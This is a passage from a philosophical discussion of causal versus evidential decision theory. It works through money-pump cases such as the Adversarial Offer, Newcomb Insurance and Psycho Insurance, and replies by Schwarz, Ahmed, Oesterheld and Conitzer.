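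With suitable payoffs, this game becomes a losing bet for a causalist. Suppose she receives $11 if she beats such a program, pays $10 if she loses, and nothing changes hands on a tie. Whatever the program plays, one of her three moves wins, one loses and one ties. The causal expected utilities of her moves therefore add up to $1, so at least one move is worth 33 cents or more. If the program beats her 40% of the time and she beats it 25% of the time, however, she loses $1.25 a round on average. Such results are better evidence about someone who plays many rounds than about someone who meets the seller once, since a program can learn a regular opponent's habits. But a seller who has watched other buyers might predict a new one slightly better than chance.

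A seller who has the source code of a deterministic computer program can predict its choices perfectly, however the program works. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this example to answer the objection that anyone so predictable isn't really following CDT, and that a true causalist would outguess the seller or act randomly. A causalist who makes this objection would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. In principle, a seller could also perfectly predict any physical agent that chooses deterministically, by copying it atom by atom and watching what the copy does.

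*When to take one box, when to take two*, a 2026 paper on Newcomb's problem, offers a new version of the unpredictability reply. It considers a causalist for whom each option looks worse as she settles on it. She keeps changing her mind until her time runs out, so her final choice depends on its exact timing. Stray thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair can affect that timing. A rule against randomizing would then amount to a rule against using CDT. The paper makes this argument about a different case and leaves open whether it extends to the Adversarial Offer.

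The argument is harder to extend here because the seller needs so little accuracy. In the other case the predictor must be right more than 75% of the time, whereas a seller can profit if wavering buyers end up with box 1 just slightly more often than with box 2. A buyer who knew that she leaned towards box 1 would correct for it, because box 2 would then look better to her, but she can't correct for a habit that only the seller has noticed. Wavering doesn't protect a deterministic program either, because a copy run by the seller will waver in exactly the same way.

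Someone who accepts that the offer is possible might still call it irrelevant because CDT is not meant for such situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a defender saying that judging CDT by the offer is "as if one evaluated a car by testing how it performs underwater". They expect few decision theorists to make this objection, since the offer resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. Even if CDT did not apply, Oesterheld and Conitzer would want some theory that gives good advice to predictable agents, including artificial ones.

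The Adversarial Offer differs from Newcomb's problem in a way that could help the causalist. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts a decision that she can reach and keep. The seller has to forecast what she does when every decision she reaches gives her a reason to change it. She could consistently think that only the first kind of prediction is possible, but that is an empirical claim, and the evidence from rock-paper-scissors counts against it.

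### Tossing a coin

Suppose the buyer does have a coin whose toss the seller cannot predict, and she uses it to choose a box. The chosen box will then hold money at least half the time, so she gains at least 50 cents on average. An evidentialist with the same coin would also use it, since the toss is no evidence that the chosen box is empty.

However, CDT never requires her to toss a coin. As with the merchant's coin, one of the alternatives always looks at least as good to her as tossing, so at most she is indifferent. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a causalist who breaks ties by alphabetical order will never toss a coin, and will lose money while fully complying with CDT. The seller may also be able to prevent ties, for instance by always leaving an extra cent in box 1.

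Other causalists would toss a coin whenever they were indifferent, so the seller needs a different offer for them. He could leave both boxes empty whenever he predicts a toss. He cannot predict how the coin will land, but he may be able to predict that the buyer will toss it. This doesn't guarantee him a profit, because the proof that one box must look worth $1.50 assumed that at least one box was full. A buyer who suspects that the seller expects a toss may think that both are empty, and under CDT she should then keep her dollar.

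Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the seller watch her choose. He still fills the boxes according to his forecast, but he takes all the money out if he sees her toss a coin or detects brain activity that shows she is counting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Randomizing now causes the boxes to be empty, so a causalist expects to lose about a dollar if she randomizes, and she doesn't. She still expects one of the boxes to be worth at least $1.50 if she chooses it outright, so she buys it and loses 25 cents on average.

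They reply to the objection that no seller could observe whether a buyer picks at random by arguing that observing this is no less realistic than predicting a choice. That seems right if the buyer tosses a coin, which anyone can see. It is less clear if she wavers between the boxes and finally takes one, because it may be hard to say whether she chose outright or picked at random in her head.

They also outline a version in which the seller does not have to watch. He leaves both boxes empty if he predicts a toss, but raises the prize to make up for her suspicion that they are empty. Suppose she is 80% sure that neither box holds money. One of the boxes then has at least a 10% chance of being full, so a $12 prize makes it worth at least $1.20 to her, and she buys it. But the seller now profits only if fewer than one in twelve of the boxes he sells are full. He has to be right more than 91%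 of the time, so this version gives up much of the advantage of needing only slight predictability.

### A buyer who never settles

Many causalists will say that the buyer has stopped deliberating too soon. They want her choice to be ratifiable, but none of her three options is. If she is sure she will buy box 1, she thinks box 2 is at least 75% likely to be full, so she would rather buy box 2. Likewise, if she is sure she will buy box 2, she would rather buy box 1. If she is sure she will walk away, she thinks each box is at least 75% likely to be full, so she expects to gain at least $1.25 by buying either one.

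If she can randomize without the seller foreseeing the result, her only ratifiable option is to take each box with probability one half, which makes money. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the seller can make randomizing lose money too, by leaving both boxes empty if he forecasts that she will randomize. Once she is sure she will randomize, she expects empty boxes and would rather keep her dollar, but once she is sure she will keep it, she expects full boxes and would rather buy one.

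In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz sets aside the "orthodox CDT" that evaluates the options using only the buyer's initial credences. On the version he prefers, she may choose only what looks best at the time of choice. That rules out all three options, so she should stay undecided. If the seller cannot predict how her indecision will end, she profits on average and so does better than an evidentialist who walks away. As in Damascus, however, her success depends on a free source of randomness, which an evidentialist would also use if she could.

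If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision ends, Schwarz thinks there is no equilibrium. With a seller who is right 75% of the time, being evenly divided between the boxes is worth −25 cents, even though each box on its own looks like a gain of 69 cents. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that she should buy a box in this case. He suggests that declining is still intuitively better, but he could also understand someone who said that rationality gives no answer.

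If rationality gives no answer, CDT neither recommends nor forbids the losing purchase, so a buyer who hands over her dollar has made no mistake according to the theory. That result is uncomfortable, because declining costs nothing and the seller is counting on her to buy.

The other possibility is that she should walk away, but a causalist will find it hard to explain why. Suppose again that the seller's errors are evenly split. Once she has resolved to walk away, she thinks each box is 87.5% likely to hold $3, so buying one seems to gain her about $1.63. The obvious reason not to buy is that any box she buys is probably empty, but that is the evidentialist's reason. She could instead compare states of mind, and say that being resolved to walk away is worth $0 while being inclined to buy is worth less. If she made this comparison in every problem, she would also resolve to take one box in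 Newcomb's problem. To avoid that, she has to make it only when there is no equilibrium. That rule is consistent, but she needs some reason to adopt it besides getting this case right.

Causalists can use the same numbers to object to the evidentialist. She declines to pay $1 for a box that she believes very probably contains $3, which a causalist may find as strange as buying a box that is probably empty. The evidentialist can answer that she keeps her dollar, while three out of four people who buy a box on this reasoning find it empty.

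### Could the buyer be part of the forecast?

The seller might make his forecast by running a detailed simulation of the buyer, who may then be unable to tell whether she is the real buyer or the simulated one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study whether this uncertainty can lead a CDT agent to follow the plan she would have wanted to commit to in advance. It can in Newcomb's problem, where an agent who is 50% confident that she is the simulation thinks that taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in the million. By CDT's calculation, one-boxing is then worth $499,500 more than two-boxing in expectation.

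The idea can also keep the buyer from taking a losing bet, provided that she and her simulation randomize independently. Suppose the seller runs one simulation, the simulated buyer cares about what the real one earns, and both use the same probabilities. Walking away can now benefit the real buyer, because a simulated buyer who walks away causes the seller to fill both boxes. The three options are equally good when she gives each a probability of one third. Each is then worth 67 cents, which is also the most that any plan made in advance could earn on average.

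But if both buyers randomize in this way, the seller's forecast matches the real choice only a third of the time, not the 75% that the case assumes. If they cannot randomize independently, perhaps because both are runs of one deterministic program, this defense of CDT fails. A buyer who is sure she will walk away expects that buying would gain her $2 if she is real and change nothing if she is simulated, so she has reason to buy after all. If she is sure she will buy box 1, switching to box 2 looks better whether she is real or simulated. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their version of CDT does not work well when agents cannot randomize.

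### Judging each option by its worst case

The proof that one box must look worth buying assumes that the buyer has a single credence for each forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a causalist could reject this assumption. The buyer might have imprecise credences, which philosophers represent as a set of probability distributions. She could then judge each option by whichever distribution in the set is worst for it.

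Suppose her set includes a distribution on which the seller is 90% likely to have forecast box 1, and another on which he is 90% likely to have forecast box 2. In the worst case, either box is worth 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70. Walking away is worth $0 on every distribution, so she walks away. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because on every distribution, including the worst, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The rule respects dominance, and it can allow her to decline the seller's offer because neither box dominates walking away, since each is worse than walking away if he forecast that she would choose it.

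The two boxes are roughly complementary bets, since whenever one is empty the other is full. Someone with a single probability distribution will always accept one of two such bets if the odds are good enough. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that someone with imprecise credences need not accept either. This is a disadvantage in ordinary life. Suppose the buyer knows nothing about how a coin is weighted. For $1 she can buy a ticket that pays $3 if it lands heads, or one that pays $3 if it lands tails. If she could have only one ticket and judged each by its worst case, she would refuse both, although together they would give her a sure profit of $1.

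The rule faces a more serious difficulty when she takes her own decision into account. Once she decides to walk away, she knows that the seller is 75% likely to have predicted this and filled both boxes. Every distribution in her set should now give each box at least a 75% chance of holding money. Even in the worst case, buying a box then has an expected gain of $1.25, so walking away is no more ratifiable under this rule than it was before. The rule keeps her from buying only if her credences stay imprecise while she decides. She might reply that an agent who is still deciding has no credences about what she will do, but causalists who appeal to deliberation and equilibrium cannot say this.

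Risk aversion is a milder form of the same caution. Solomon uses it to defend CDT in the Frustrater, a similar case in which the safe option is an envelope of cash. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, which starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvements, weighting them by less than their probabilities. In his example, the weight is the square of the probability. Applied to the Adversarial Offer, this rule values a box that has probability p of holding money at −1 + 3p². A buyer who is evenly divided between the boxes puts p at 56.25%, so each looks like a loss of about 5 cents, and she starts to consider buying neither.

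As she becomes more inclined to walk away, she grows more confident that the seller foresaw this and filled both boxes, which makes buying look better. Buying and walking away look equally good to her once she is about 5% inclined to walk away, so she goes no further. Walking away would be ratifiable only if she gave an 87.5% chance of gaining money a weight of less than one third, which is a very strong aversion to risk.

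### Playing again and again

Stuart Armstrong described a nearly identical game that repeats. The player may say "zero", say "one" or leave. A predictor called Omega forecasts which number she will say. If Omega is right, she loses 1 and the game starts again. If Omega is wrong, she gains 3 and the game ends. Whatever she believes about the forecast, at least one of the two numbers has, by her estimate, a 50% or better chance of not being the one Omega forecast. The causal expected utility of saying that number is at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so she plays. If Omega never errs, she loses every round and keeps playing, because the same calculation applies each time.

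A causalist can notice that Omega has been right a thousand times and expect it to be right again. But this belief is about whether her choice will match the forecast, and CDT does not use it when she compares the two numbers. Armstrong concluded that she would go on losing for ever, but his explanation, that she can never learn that Omega predicts her well, is not quite right.

She can use it when she thinks about later rounds, however. If she plays now and loses, she faces the game again. Suppose she expects to lose a total of L in those later rounds, and thinks Omega is equally likely to have forecast either choice this time. Playing is then worth 1 − L/2 to her, so she leaves once L is greater than 2. She goes on losing forever only if she treats each round as the last. Someone who receives a fresh Adversarial Offer every morning cannot escape this way, because refusing today's boxes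 will not stop the seller from coming back tomorrow. She therefore has no reason to refuse, and she loses 25 cents a day on average.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a kind of agent that does learn to refuse. The paper uses a simpler offer, in which a program chooses between a safe option that pays 1/2 and a risky option that pays 1 if the program would choose the safe option here, and 0 otherwise. The standard theory requires an agent to know every logical fact, including its own choice, and to choose the best option. No agent can do both in this problem, because if it knew it would choose the safe option, the risky one would be better, and if it knew it would choose the risky one, the safe one would be better. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore study what an agent with limited computing power should learn from facing the problem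 many times.

Their agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain payoff. The agent also estimates what it will earn in each round. It must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its earnings on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the payoffs in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

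One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 1/2. The safe option always pays that much, so the agent cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's own estimates must eventually be at least 1/2. Those estimates must not be too high on average, so the agent must also earn 1/2 on average, which it can do only by choosing the safe option in almost every round. A rival hypothesis might recommend the risky option and promise 1, but the agent would earn 0 each time it tried this, because the risky option pays nothing to a program that takes it. The agent judges the risky option by what it earned from taking it, whereas a causalist judges each box by how likely it was to be full before she chose.

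## Newcomb Insurance: a side bet on the predictor

In the preface to *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed writes that his argument consists largely of "schemes for extracting money" from people who give causal beliefs a special role in decisions. The seller's boxes would be such a scheme, but a causalist can expect to profit from Newcomb Insurance, a case in the book's seventh chapter. Ahmed uses the case to attack a reason causalists give for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

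The agent first chooses between one box and two, as in Newcomb's problem, except that the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that she would take it alone, and otherwise nothing. Then, before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Weirich reports these stakes, and Schwarz gives the same ones in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

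She is almost certain that the predictor foresaw how many boxes she would take. The last column of the table shows what each plan earns on average if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | $125 | −$75 | $123 |
| One box, bet on an error | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accuracy | $25 | $25 | $25 |
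| Two boxes, bet on an error | $175 | −$25 | −$23 |

A sophisticated causalist starts with the second choice, the bet. By then she has taken her boxes and is 99% confident that the predictor foresaw which ones she would take. A bet on accuracy is worth 0.99 × $25 − 0.01 × $75 = $24 to her, and a bet on an error is worth −$24, so she will bet on accuracy. An evidentialist would do the same, because the predictor made no forecast about the bet and the two theories therefore agree about it.

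Now she goes back to the first choice, knowing how she will bet. Let x be her credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Then:

U(one-boxing) = 125x − 75(1 − x) = 200x − 75

U(two-boxing) = 25

One-boxing is better than two-boxing if x is above one half, and worse if x is below it. The transparent box is empty, so taking it adds nothing to her winnings, and her first choice matters only because it helps determine whether she wins the bet. Both choices are ratifiable, because an agent who is sure of either one is nearly sure that the predictor forecast it. CDT can therefore lead her to bet on accuracy and either one-box or two-box, depending on which forecast she expects.

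Both of these plans are dominated. Two-boxing and betting on an error pays $50 more than one-boxing and betting on accuracy, whatever the forecast was. One-boxing and betting on an error likewise pays $50 more than two-boxing and betting on accuracy. This is because the plans in each pair amount to the same bet at different stakes. For example, someone who either one-boxes and bets on accuracy or two-boxes and bets on an error wins her bet if the predictor forecast one-boxing. But the first plan pays $25 for a win and loses $75 otherwise, while the second pays $75 for a win and loses $25 otherwise.

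The causalist ends up in this position even if she doesn't look ahead. Ahmed also considers "myopic" choice, in which an agent follows the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will stick to it. A myopic causalist starts a plan that ends with betting that the predictor was wrong, then changes her mind and bets that it was right. Anyone who bets that the predictor was right ends up with a dominated plan, however she made her first choice.

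### The principle under attack

Causalists often argue for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem by pointing out that a one-boxer knows she is leaving $1,000 behind. Ahmed thinks this argument relies on what he calls the could-have-done-better principle. As Weirich reports it, taking an option is irrational if you know that, as things stand, an "identifiable alternative" would have left you better off. Because the alternative must be identifiable, the principle doesn't make it irrational to buy a lottery ticket when you know that another ticket would have won but can't tell which one.

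If it is irrational to choose one act while knowing that a particular alternative would have been better, Ahmed then asks, why isn't it irrational to make two choices while knowing that a particular alternative pair would have been better? A causalist makes such a pair of choices in Newcomb Insurance, since she could work out in advance that reversing both would bring her another $50. Ahmed concludes that causalists have no good reason to hold the principle for single acts either, and so cannot use it to defend two-boxing.

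The argument does not show that violating the sequential principle makes causalists poorer than evidentialists. An evidentialist one-boxes and bets on accuracy, which earns $123 on average. Her plan is also dominated, by two-boxing and betting on an error, which is the only plan that loses money on average. Being dominated doesn't trouble her, since she rejects the could-have-done-better principle for single acts and has no reason to accept it for sequences. A causalist who expects a forecast of one-boxing follows the evidentialist's plan and earns the same amount. A causalist who expects a forecast of two-boxing still makes a profit, though only $25.

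The strength of Ahmed's argument also depends on how we read the sequential principle. Suppose that the predictor never errs. An agent who has settled on one-boxing and betting on an error knows that she will get $75, and that she would have got $175 by taking both boxes and making the same bet. An agent who has settled on two-boxing and betting on an error knows that she will lose $25, and that she would have gained $75 by taking one box. If agents may use what their own plans reveal about the prediction, the principle rules out all four plans, so recommending one of them is no special problem for CDT. Ahmed's argument is better if the principle rules out only dominated plans, because it then allows the two plans that bet on an error and still rules out the two that CDT might lead to.

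### Why a sequence is not an option

Schwarz accepts that CDT can violate the sequential principle, but he denies that causalists have any reason to hold it. In his view, the principle for single acts is plausible because an agent should do as well as she can in her present situation, and she fails to do so if she knows that another act open to her would turn out better. But when she chooses her boxes, she can't yet place the bet. She can only predict it, much as she would predict someone else's choice.

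Nobody thinks the could-have-done-better principle holds for groups of people. If both suspects in a Prisoner's Dilemma confess, each would have been better off if both had stayed silent. That doesn't show that either made the wrong choice, because neither could choose for the other. Schwarz thinks the same is true of an agent and her later self.

Suppose the agent in Newcomb Insurance is about to take one box and is confident that it holds $100. She expects to bet that the prediction was right and end up with $125. If she took both boxes instead, she would still make that bet, and she would get only $25. Once she has taken one box, she could change her bet, but that would reduce her winnings to $75. To get $175, she would have to change both choices, and she can't do that at any point.

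Schwarz uses the same reasoning to deny that she will regret her first choice. After taking one box, she might think that she should have taken both, because she could now bet on an error and make $175. But if she had taken both, she would now be confident that the predictor had forecast two-boxing, and she would bet on accuracy. She would like to have chosen differently before *and* to choose differently now. She already had that preference when she chose her boxes, so she has not changed her mind.

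Weirich gives a similar reply. An agent has direct control over the options in front of her, but only indirect control over a sequence, which she carries out one step at a time. Weirich holds that we should evaluate an option by comparing it with its alternatives, and a sequence by evaluating its steps. If each step is rational, so is the sequence, even if another sequence would have paid more.

Ahmed doubts that causalists have any motive for treating single acts and sequences differently, which seems unfair to them. Under CDT, an agent should compare the things she can bring about, so a causalist has to ask what those things are. Often they don't include a desirable sequence. Someone who knows that she would accept an invitation to write an article and then never finish it should usually decline, even though accepting and writing it would be best.

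However, these comparisons do not fit Newcomb Insurance very well. The two suspects want different things, and the person who never finishes the article is being lazy. The agent in Newcomb Insurance wants the same thing at both stages, as much money as possible, and she reasons carefully throughout. One would expect such an agent to have no trouble cooperating with herself. Schwarz raises this problem himself and thinks it is a better puzzle than Ahmed's original one.

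### Two choices or one

Suppose that the agent has just decided to take both boxes and will place her bet a minute later. She learns nothing unexpected in that minute, and her desires stay the same. Schwarz observes that the delay therefore seems irrelevant, so she might as well make both choices at once, which seems no different from making a single choice among the four plans. But CDT gives different advice about the single choice than about the two choices made separately.

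To see why, imagine that she fills in one form stating both how many boxes she wants and how she will bet. She can now compare the four rows of the table directly. The two plans that bet on accuracy are dominated, and she can't settle on either of the others. If she is sure she will one-box and bet on an error, she expects the predictor to have forecast one-boxing, and would rather two-box. If she is sure she will two-box and bet on an error, she expects a forecast of two-boxing, and would rather one-box. Schwarz finds that her only equilibrium is to be evenly divided between these two plans, if the predictor can foresee her indecision but not how it will end. Each forecast is then equally likely, and her state is worth $75.

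So if she fills in one form, she bets on an error, and if she fills in two, she can take one box and then bet on accuracy. (She could also stay undecided about the boxes and then bet on an error, which would match the advice about one form, but Schwarz thinks she should prefer the better equilibrium, in which she one-boxes.)

Schwarz answers that the delay matters because it changes what the agent controls. With one form, she controls both choices at once, so she has the option of two-boxing and betting on an error, which she never has with two forms. Her options differ between the cases even if her beliefs and desires are the same, so CDT can give different advice without contradicting itself. It makes sense to demand that her separate choices add up to the best plan only if she can choose a plan, and with two forms she can't.

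This explanation is consistent, but it depends on the agent being unable to control her later bet by deciding on it in advance. People often decide in the morning what they will do in the evening, and then do it, so the causalist has to explain why the agent can't simply resolve to two-box and then bet on an error. The causalist has to say that she will not keep this resolution. After taking both boxes, she will think that betting on accuracy is worth $48 more than betting on an error, and a sophisticated agent foresees this. The evidentialist can hardly object, because she would make the same bet. But the causalist has to accept that the agent would have bound herself in the morning not to make a bet that she will later be right to make.

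Schwarz also considers a predictor who can foresee how the agent's indecision will end. Being divided between the two plans that involve betting on an error is then worth only $25, so it is no longer an equilibrium. If the predictor never errs, the new equilibrium is to bet on accuracy while being evenly divided between one-boxing and two-boxing, which is worth $75. The advice about the bet is now the same for one form as for two, which makes the puzzle less striking. But if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, this state is worth $74, while each plan that involves betting on an error looks worth $75. The agent then has a reason to leave this state too, and no equilibrium remains.

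### Adding a coin

With one form, the causalist can't settle on any of the four plans, so none of this shows that she will abandon a plan she could have settled on. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, proves a more general result. If a plan is ratifiable at the outset, the rest of it is still ratifiable after the agent has carried out the first part, provided she gets no new information about the world in the meantime. The idea behind the proof is that an agent who is sure she will follow a plan already expects to take its first step, so taking it does not change her beliefs. The ways she could later depart from the plan are all among the alternatives she has already compared with it.

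This guarantee applies only to an agent who has begun to carry out the plan, and does not ensure that she will begin. To show this, Schwarz gives her a third option at the first stage, which is to let a fair coin decide how many boxes she takes. The predictor infallibly foresees whether she will toss the coin, but not how it will land.

With a single form, she can now settle on tossing the coin and betting that the predictor erred. If she is sure she will do this, each forecast is equally likely, the plan is worth $75, and no other plan looks better. With two forms, she can take one box and then bet that the predictor was right, which brings her $125. So a causalist who can choose both acts together averages $50 less than one who has to choose them separately. Schwarz says that if she could bind her later choice, she should not do so.

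It seems strange that more control could make her worse off. Schwarz explains that it does not make her any worse at using what she has been given. If the opaque box holds $100, then tossing the coin and betting on an error is worth $125, the same as one-boxing and betting on accuracy. If the box is empty, the coin plan is worth $25, while the other loses $75. But an agent who can settle on one-boxing is certain to find $100 in the box, and an agent who tosses the coin finds it there only half the time. The extra control is bad news about what the predictor has done. (By the causalist's own answer to "Why ain'cha rich?", the larger winnings of the agent with two forms do not show that she chose more wisely.)

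The example works only if the predictor is infallible about everything except the coin. Suppose instead that it is right about 99% of the agents who choose their boxes outright. An agent who is sure that she will one-box values one-boxing at $123. She values tossing the coin, and then betting on an error, at 0.99 × $125 + 0.01 × $25 = $124. One-boxing is therefore no longer ratifiable, and neither is two-boxing, which also falls short by $1. She tosses the coin and bets on an error, just as she would with a single form, and this plan is not dominated.

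So unless the predictor is infallible, Ahmed's case works only against an agent who has no free source of randomness, as was true of the Damascus case with the merchant's coin. But the causalist gains nothing by having one. With a free coin she satisfies the sequential principle and earns $75 on average, while an evidentialist who has the same coin does not use it, violates the principle and earns $123.

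### Evidence before and after the choice

In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed traces the problem to the way CDT ignores the evidence an act would provide when the agent is deciding whether to perform it, but uses that evidence in her later decisions once she has acted. In Newcomb Insurance, she ignores what two-boxing would suggest about the prediction when she chooses between the boxes, then relies on it to place her bet after taking both.

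A causalist will see nothing wrong with this. At the first stage, the agent is deciding whether to perform the act, and the forecast will be the same whichever way she decides. By the second stage, the act is in the past and no longer up to her, so she treats it as evidence about the forecast, as she would anyone else's act.

The evidentialist still has an advantage in this case. She takes account of what her choice of boxes reveals both before and after she makes it, so she one-boxes and bets on accuracy whether she fills in one form or two. It is unclear how far this advantage extends. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) considers recent charges that EDT and CDT are both dynamically inconsistent. It argues that, on the assumptions behind those charges, any theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent too.

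Some causalists would rather change the theory than defend valuing present and future acts differently. In response to a sequential case of Spencer's, Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, proposes a version of CDT that removes this mismatch. In Newcomb Insurance, an agent who ranked whole plans by U and then stuck to them would avoid the dominated ones. But she would have to bet that the predictor had erred while 99% confident that it had not. If she had also taken both boxes, she would lose $23 on average.

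Schwarz's reply therefore seems the better one for a causalist here, where she can violate the sequential principle and still make a profit. The reply is less satisfying in Psycho-Insurance, the companion case in Ahmed's next chapter, where the two choices together are certain to lose money.

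## Insurance bets that lock in a loss

In Psycho Insurance, an agent can press a button or leave it alone. A predictor has already forecast which she will do. Pressing costs her $1 if the predictor forecast that she would press, and pays her $1 if it forecast that she would not. Leaving the button alone costs nothing. After acting, but before learning the forecast, she can bet that it was accurate. The bet pays 50 cents if the forecast was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong. She knows all this from the start, and she is highly confident that the predictor has forecast her choice correctly.

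| | Predictor forecast pressing | Predictor forecast not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, then decline the bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, then decline the bet | $0 | $0 |

An agent who presses the button and then bets loses 50 cents whether the forecast was right or wrong, when she could have done neither and lost nothing. If the forecast was right, she loses $1 on the button and wins 50 cents on the bet. If it was wrong, she wins $1 on the button and loses $1.50 on the bet.

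A sophisticated causalist starts with the bet. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Once she has acted, the bet is worth 0.99 × $0.50 − 0.01 × $1.50 = $0.48 to her, so she will take it whether or not she has pressed. (She would take it at any accuracy above 75%.) Now let x be her credence, before she acts, that the predictor forecast pressing. Then:

U(pressing) = −0.50

U(not pressing) = −1.50x + 0.50(1 − x) = 0.50 − 2x

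A causalist who thinks it more than 50% likely that the predictor forecast pressing will press the button, take the bet and lose 50 cents. *A dutch book against CDT?* by Schwarz reports that Ahmed calls this a "diachronic Dutch Book", meaning one whose bets come at different times. An evidentialist takes the bet without pressing the button and gains 48 cents on average.

In Newcomb Insurance, the causalist followed a dominated plan but could still expect a profit, whereas here she can be certain of a loss. But a bookmaker who offered the button and the bet to everyone would not necessarily make money, while the seller in the Adversarial Offer needed only a buyer who followed CDT. The bookmaker gains 50 cents from each customer who presses and bets, and loses 48 cents on average to each one who only bets, so about half of his customers have to press for him to break even.

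The bet also makes the decision self-reinforcing, which is Gallow's term in *Escaping the Cycle* for a decision between two options where each looks better than the other once the agent has chosen it. Becoming more inclined to press raises x. Without the bet, pressing is worth 1 − 2x, so the causalist would press only if x were below one half, and a higher x gives her a reason not to. With the bet, a higher x makes pressing look even better. So the causalist who loses 50 cents can settle on pressing and stay content with her choice.

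Some evidentialists could lose the money too. Ahmed presents the case in a chapter about whether people deciding what to do should treat their own acts as evidence about the past. Some philosophers say they should not, and on that view even EDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist who held this view would also press if x were above one half, and would take the bet after acting.

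### Three places to stop

Schwarz replies that we have to ask whether x, the agent's credence, is supposed to be above one half when she begins to deliberate or when she finishes. Ahmed doesn't say. Suppose she begins with x at 0.7. She trusts the predictor, so her opinion about the forecast depends on what she thinks she will do, and x will change as she makes up her mind. Schwarz therefore looks for the states in which her deliberation could stop. He assumes the predictor can foresee what she will do even if she remains undecided. The table treats the predictor as practically infallible.

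| State she ends in | x | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on pressing | near 1 | −$0.50 | −$1.50 | −$0.50 |
| Evenly divided | one half | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Settled on not pressing | near 0 | −$0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

All three states appear to be equilibria. The evenly divided state is worth $0 because she will either press and lose 50 cents or not press and gain 50 cents. But it is unstable, since a slight lean towards either act makes that act look better.

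CDT's recommendation now depends on which equilibria it accepts. Permissive CDT lets the agent choose any ratifiable option, while best-equilibrium CDT lets her choose only the best of these, ranked by expected utility given that she has chosen it. On the best-equilibrium version, she doesn't press the button and takes the bet, as the evidentialist does, whatever her initial credence. The permissive version seems to allow her to press and lose 50 cents, which Schwarz counts as a reason to prefer the best-equilibrium version.

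If an agent starts with x at 0.7, pressing is worth −50 cents to her and not pressing is worth −90 cents. She would end up pressing if she kept moving towards whichever act looked better. Best-equilibrium CDT instead requires her to settle on not pressing, which looks worse until x falls. Schwarz answers that once she is convinced that not pressing is right, she will also be convinced that she won't press, and therefore that the predictor didn't forecast that she would. *When to take one box, when to take two* gives this some support. It discusses Newcomb Insurance, where the agent's first choice also seems to depend on her initial credences, and doubts that impressions she formed before deliberating should settle what she does.

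A critic can also ask why one equilibrium is better than another, since nothing the agent does will change the forecast. Being settled on not pressing is better for her because it indicates that the predictor forecast that she wouldn't press. Schwarz says in a post on dynamic consistency that a better equilibrium is better because it carries better news about the agent's options. Causalists normally refuse to choose acts for the news they bring. Schwarz can reply that the news only helps her choose among options that have already passed the causalist's test, so it can never lead her to one-box in Newcomb's problem. This position is consistent, but it means she avoids the sure loss by considering evidence that Ahmed faults CDT for leaving out.

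Best-equilibrium CDT can also make an agent abandon a plan partway through, as Schwarz shows with a case called Two Buttons. An agent can press one button now and another later, and an infallible predictor has forecast both choices. If it forecast that she would press only the first button, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If it forecast anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. Considering both choices together, the only plan she can settle on is to press both buttons, for $10. After she has pressed the first, however, she can settle either on pressing the second, for $10, or on leaving it alone, for $12. Best-equilibrium CDT tells her to leave it alone, which earns her $2 more than her original plan, while permissive CDT also allows her to press it. Neither version gives the causalist everything she might want. Permissive CDT lets her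 complete any plan she could have settled on, but only best-equilibrium CDT keeps her from pressing in Psycho Insurance.

Ahmed also assumes that if the agent in Psycho Insurance could choose her whole plan at once, she would decline the bet under CDT, because both plans that include it are dominated. Schwarz disagrees. If she is sure she will neither press the button nor bet, she expects the predictor to have forecast that she won't press, so she would rather press and collect $1. If she is sure she will press and not bet, she expects to lose $1, so she would rather neither press nor bet. If the predictor can foresee how indecision ends, her only equilibrium is to be sure of betting and evenly divided about pressing. She therefore bets whether she chooses the acts together or separately.

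### If she had not pressed

Schwarz also suggests that even permissive CDT may forbid pressing. An agent who is settled on pressing is confident that the predictor forecast it. She thinks that leaving the button alone would cost her $1.50, but this assumes that she would still take the bet. That depends on whether she would respond to leaving the button alone by changing her mind about the forecast or by concluding that the predictor had made a mistake.

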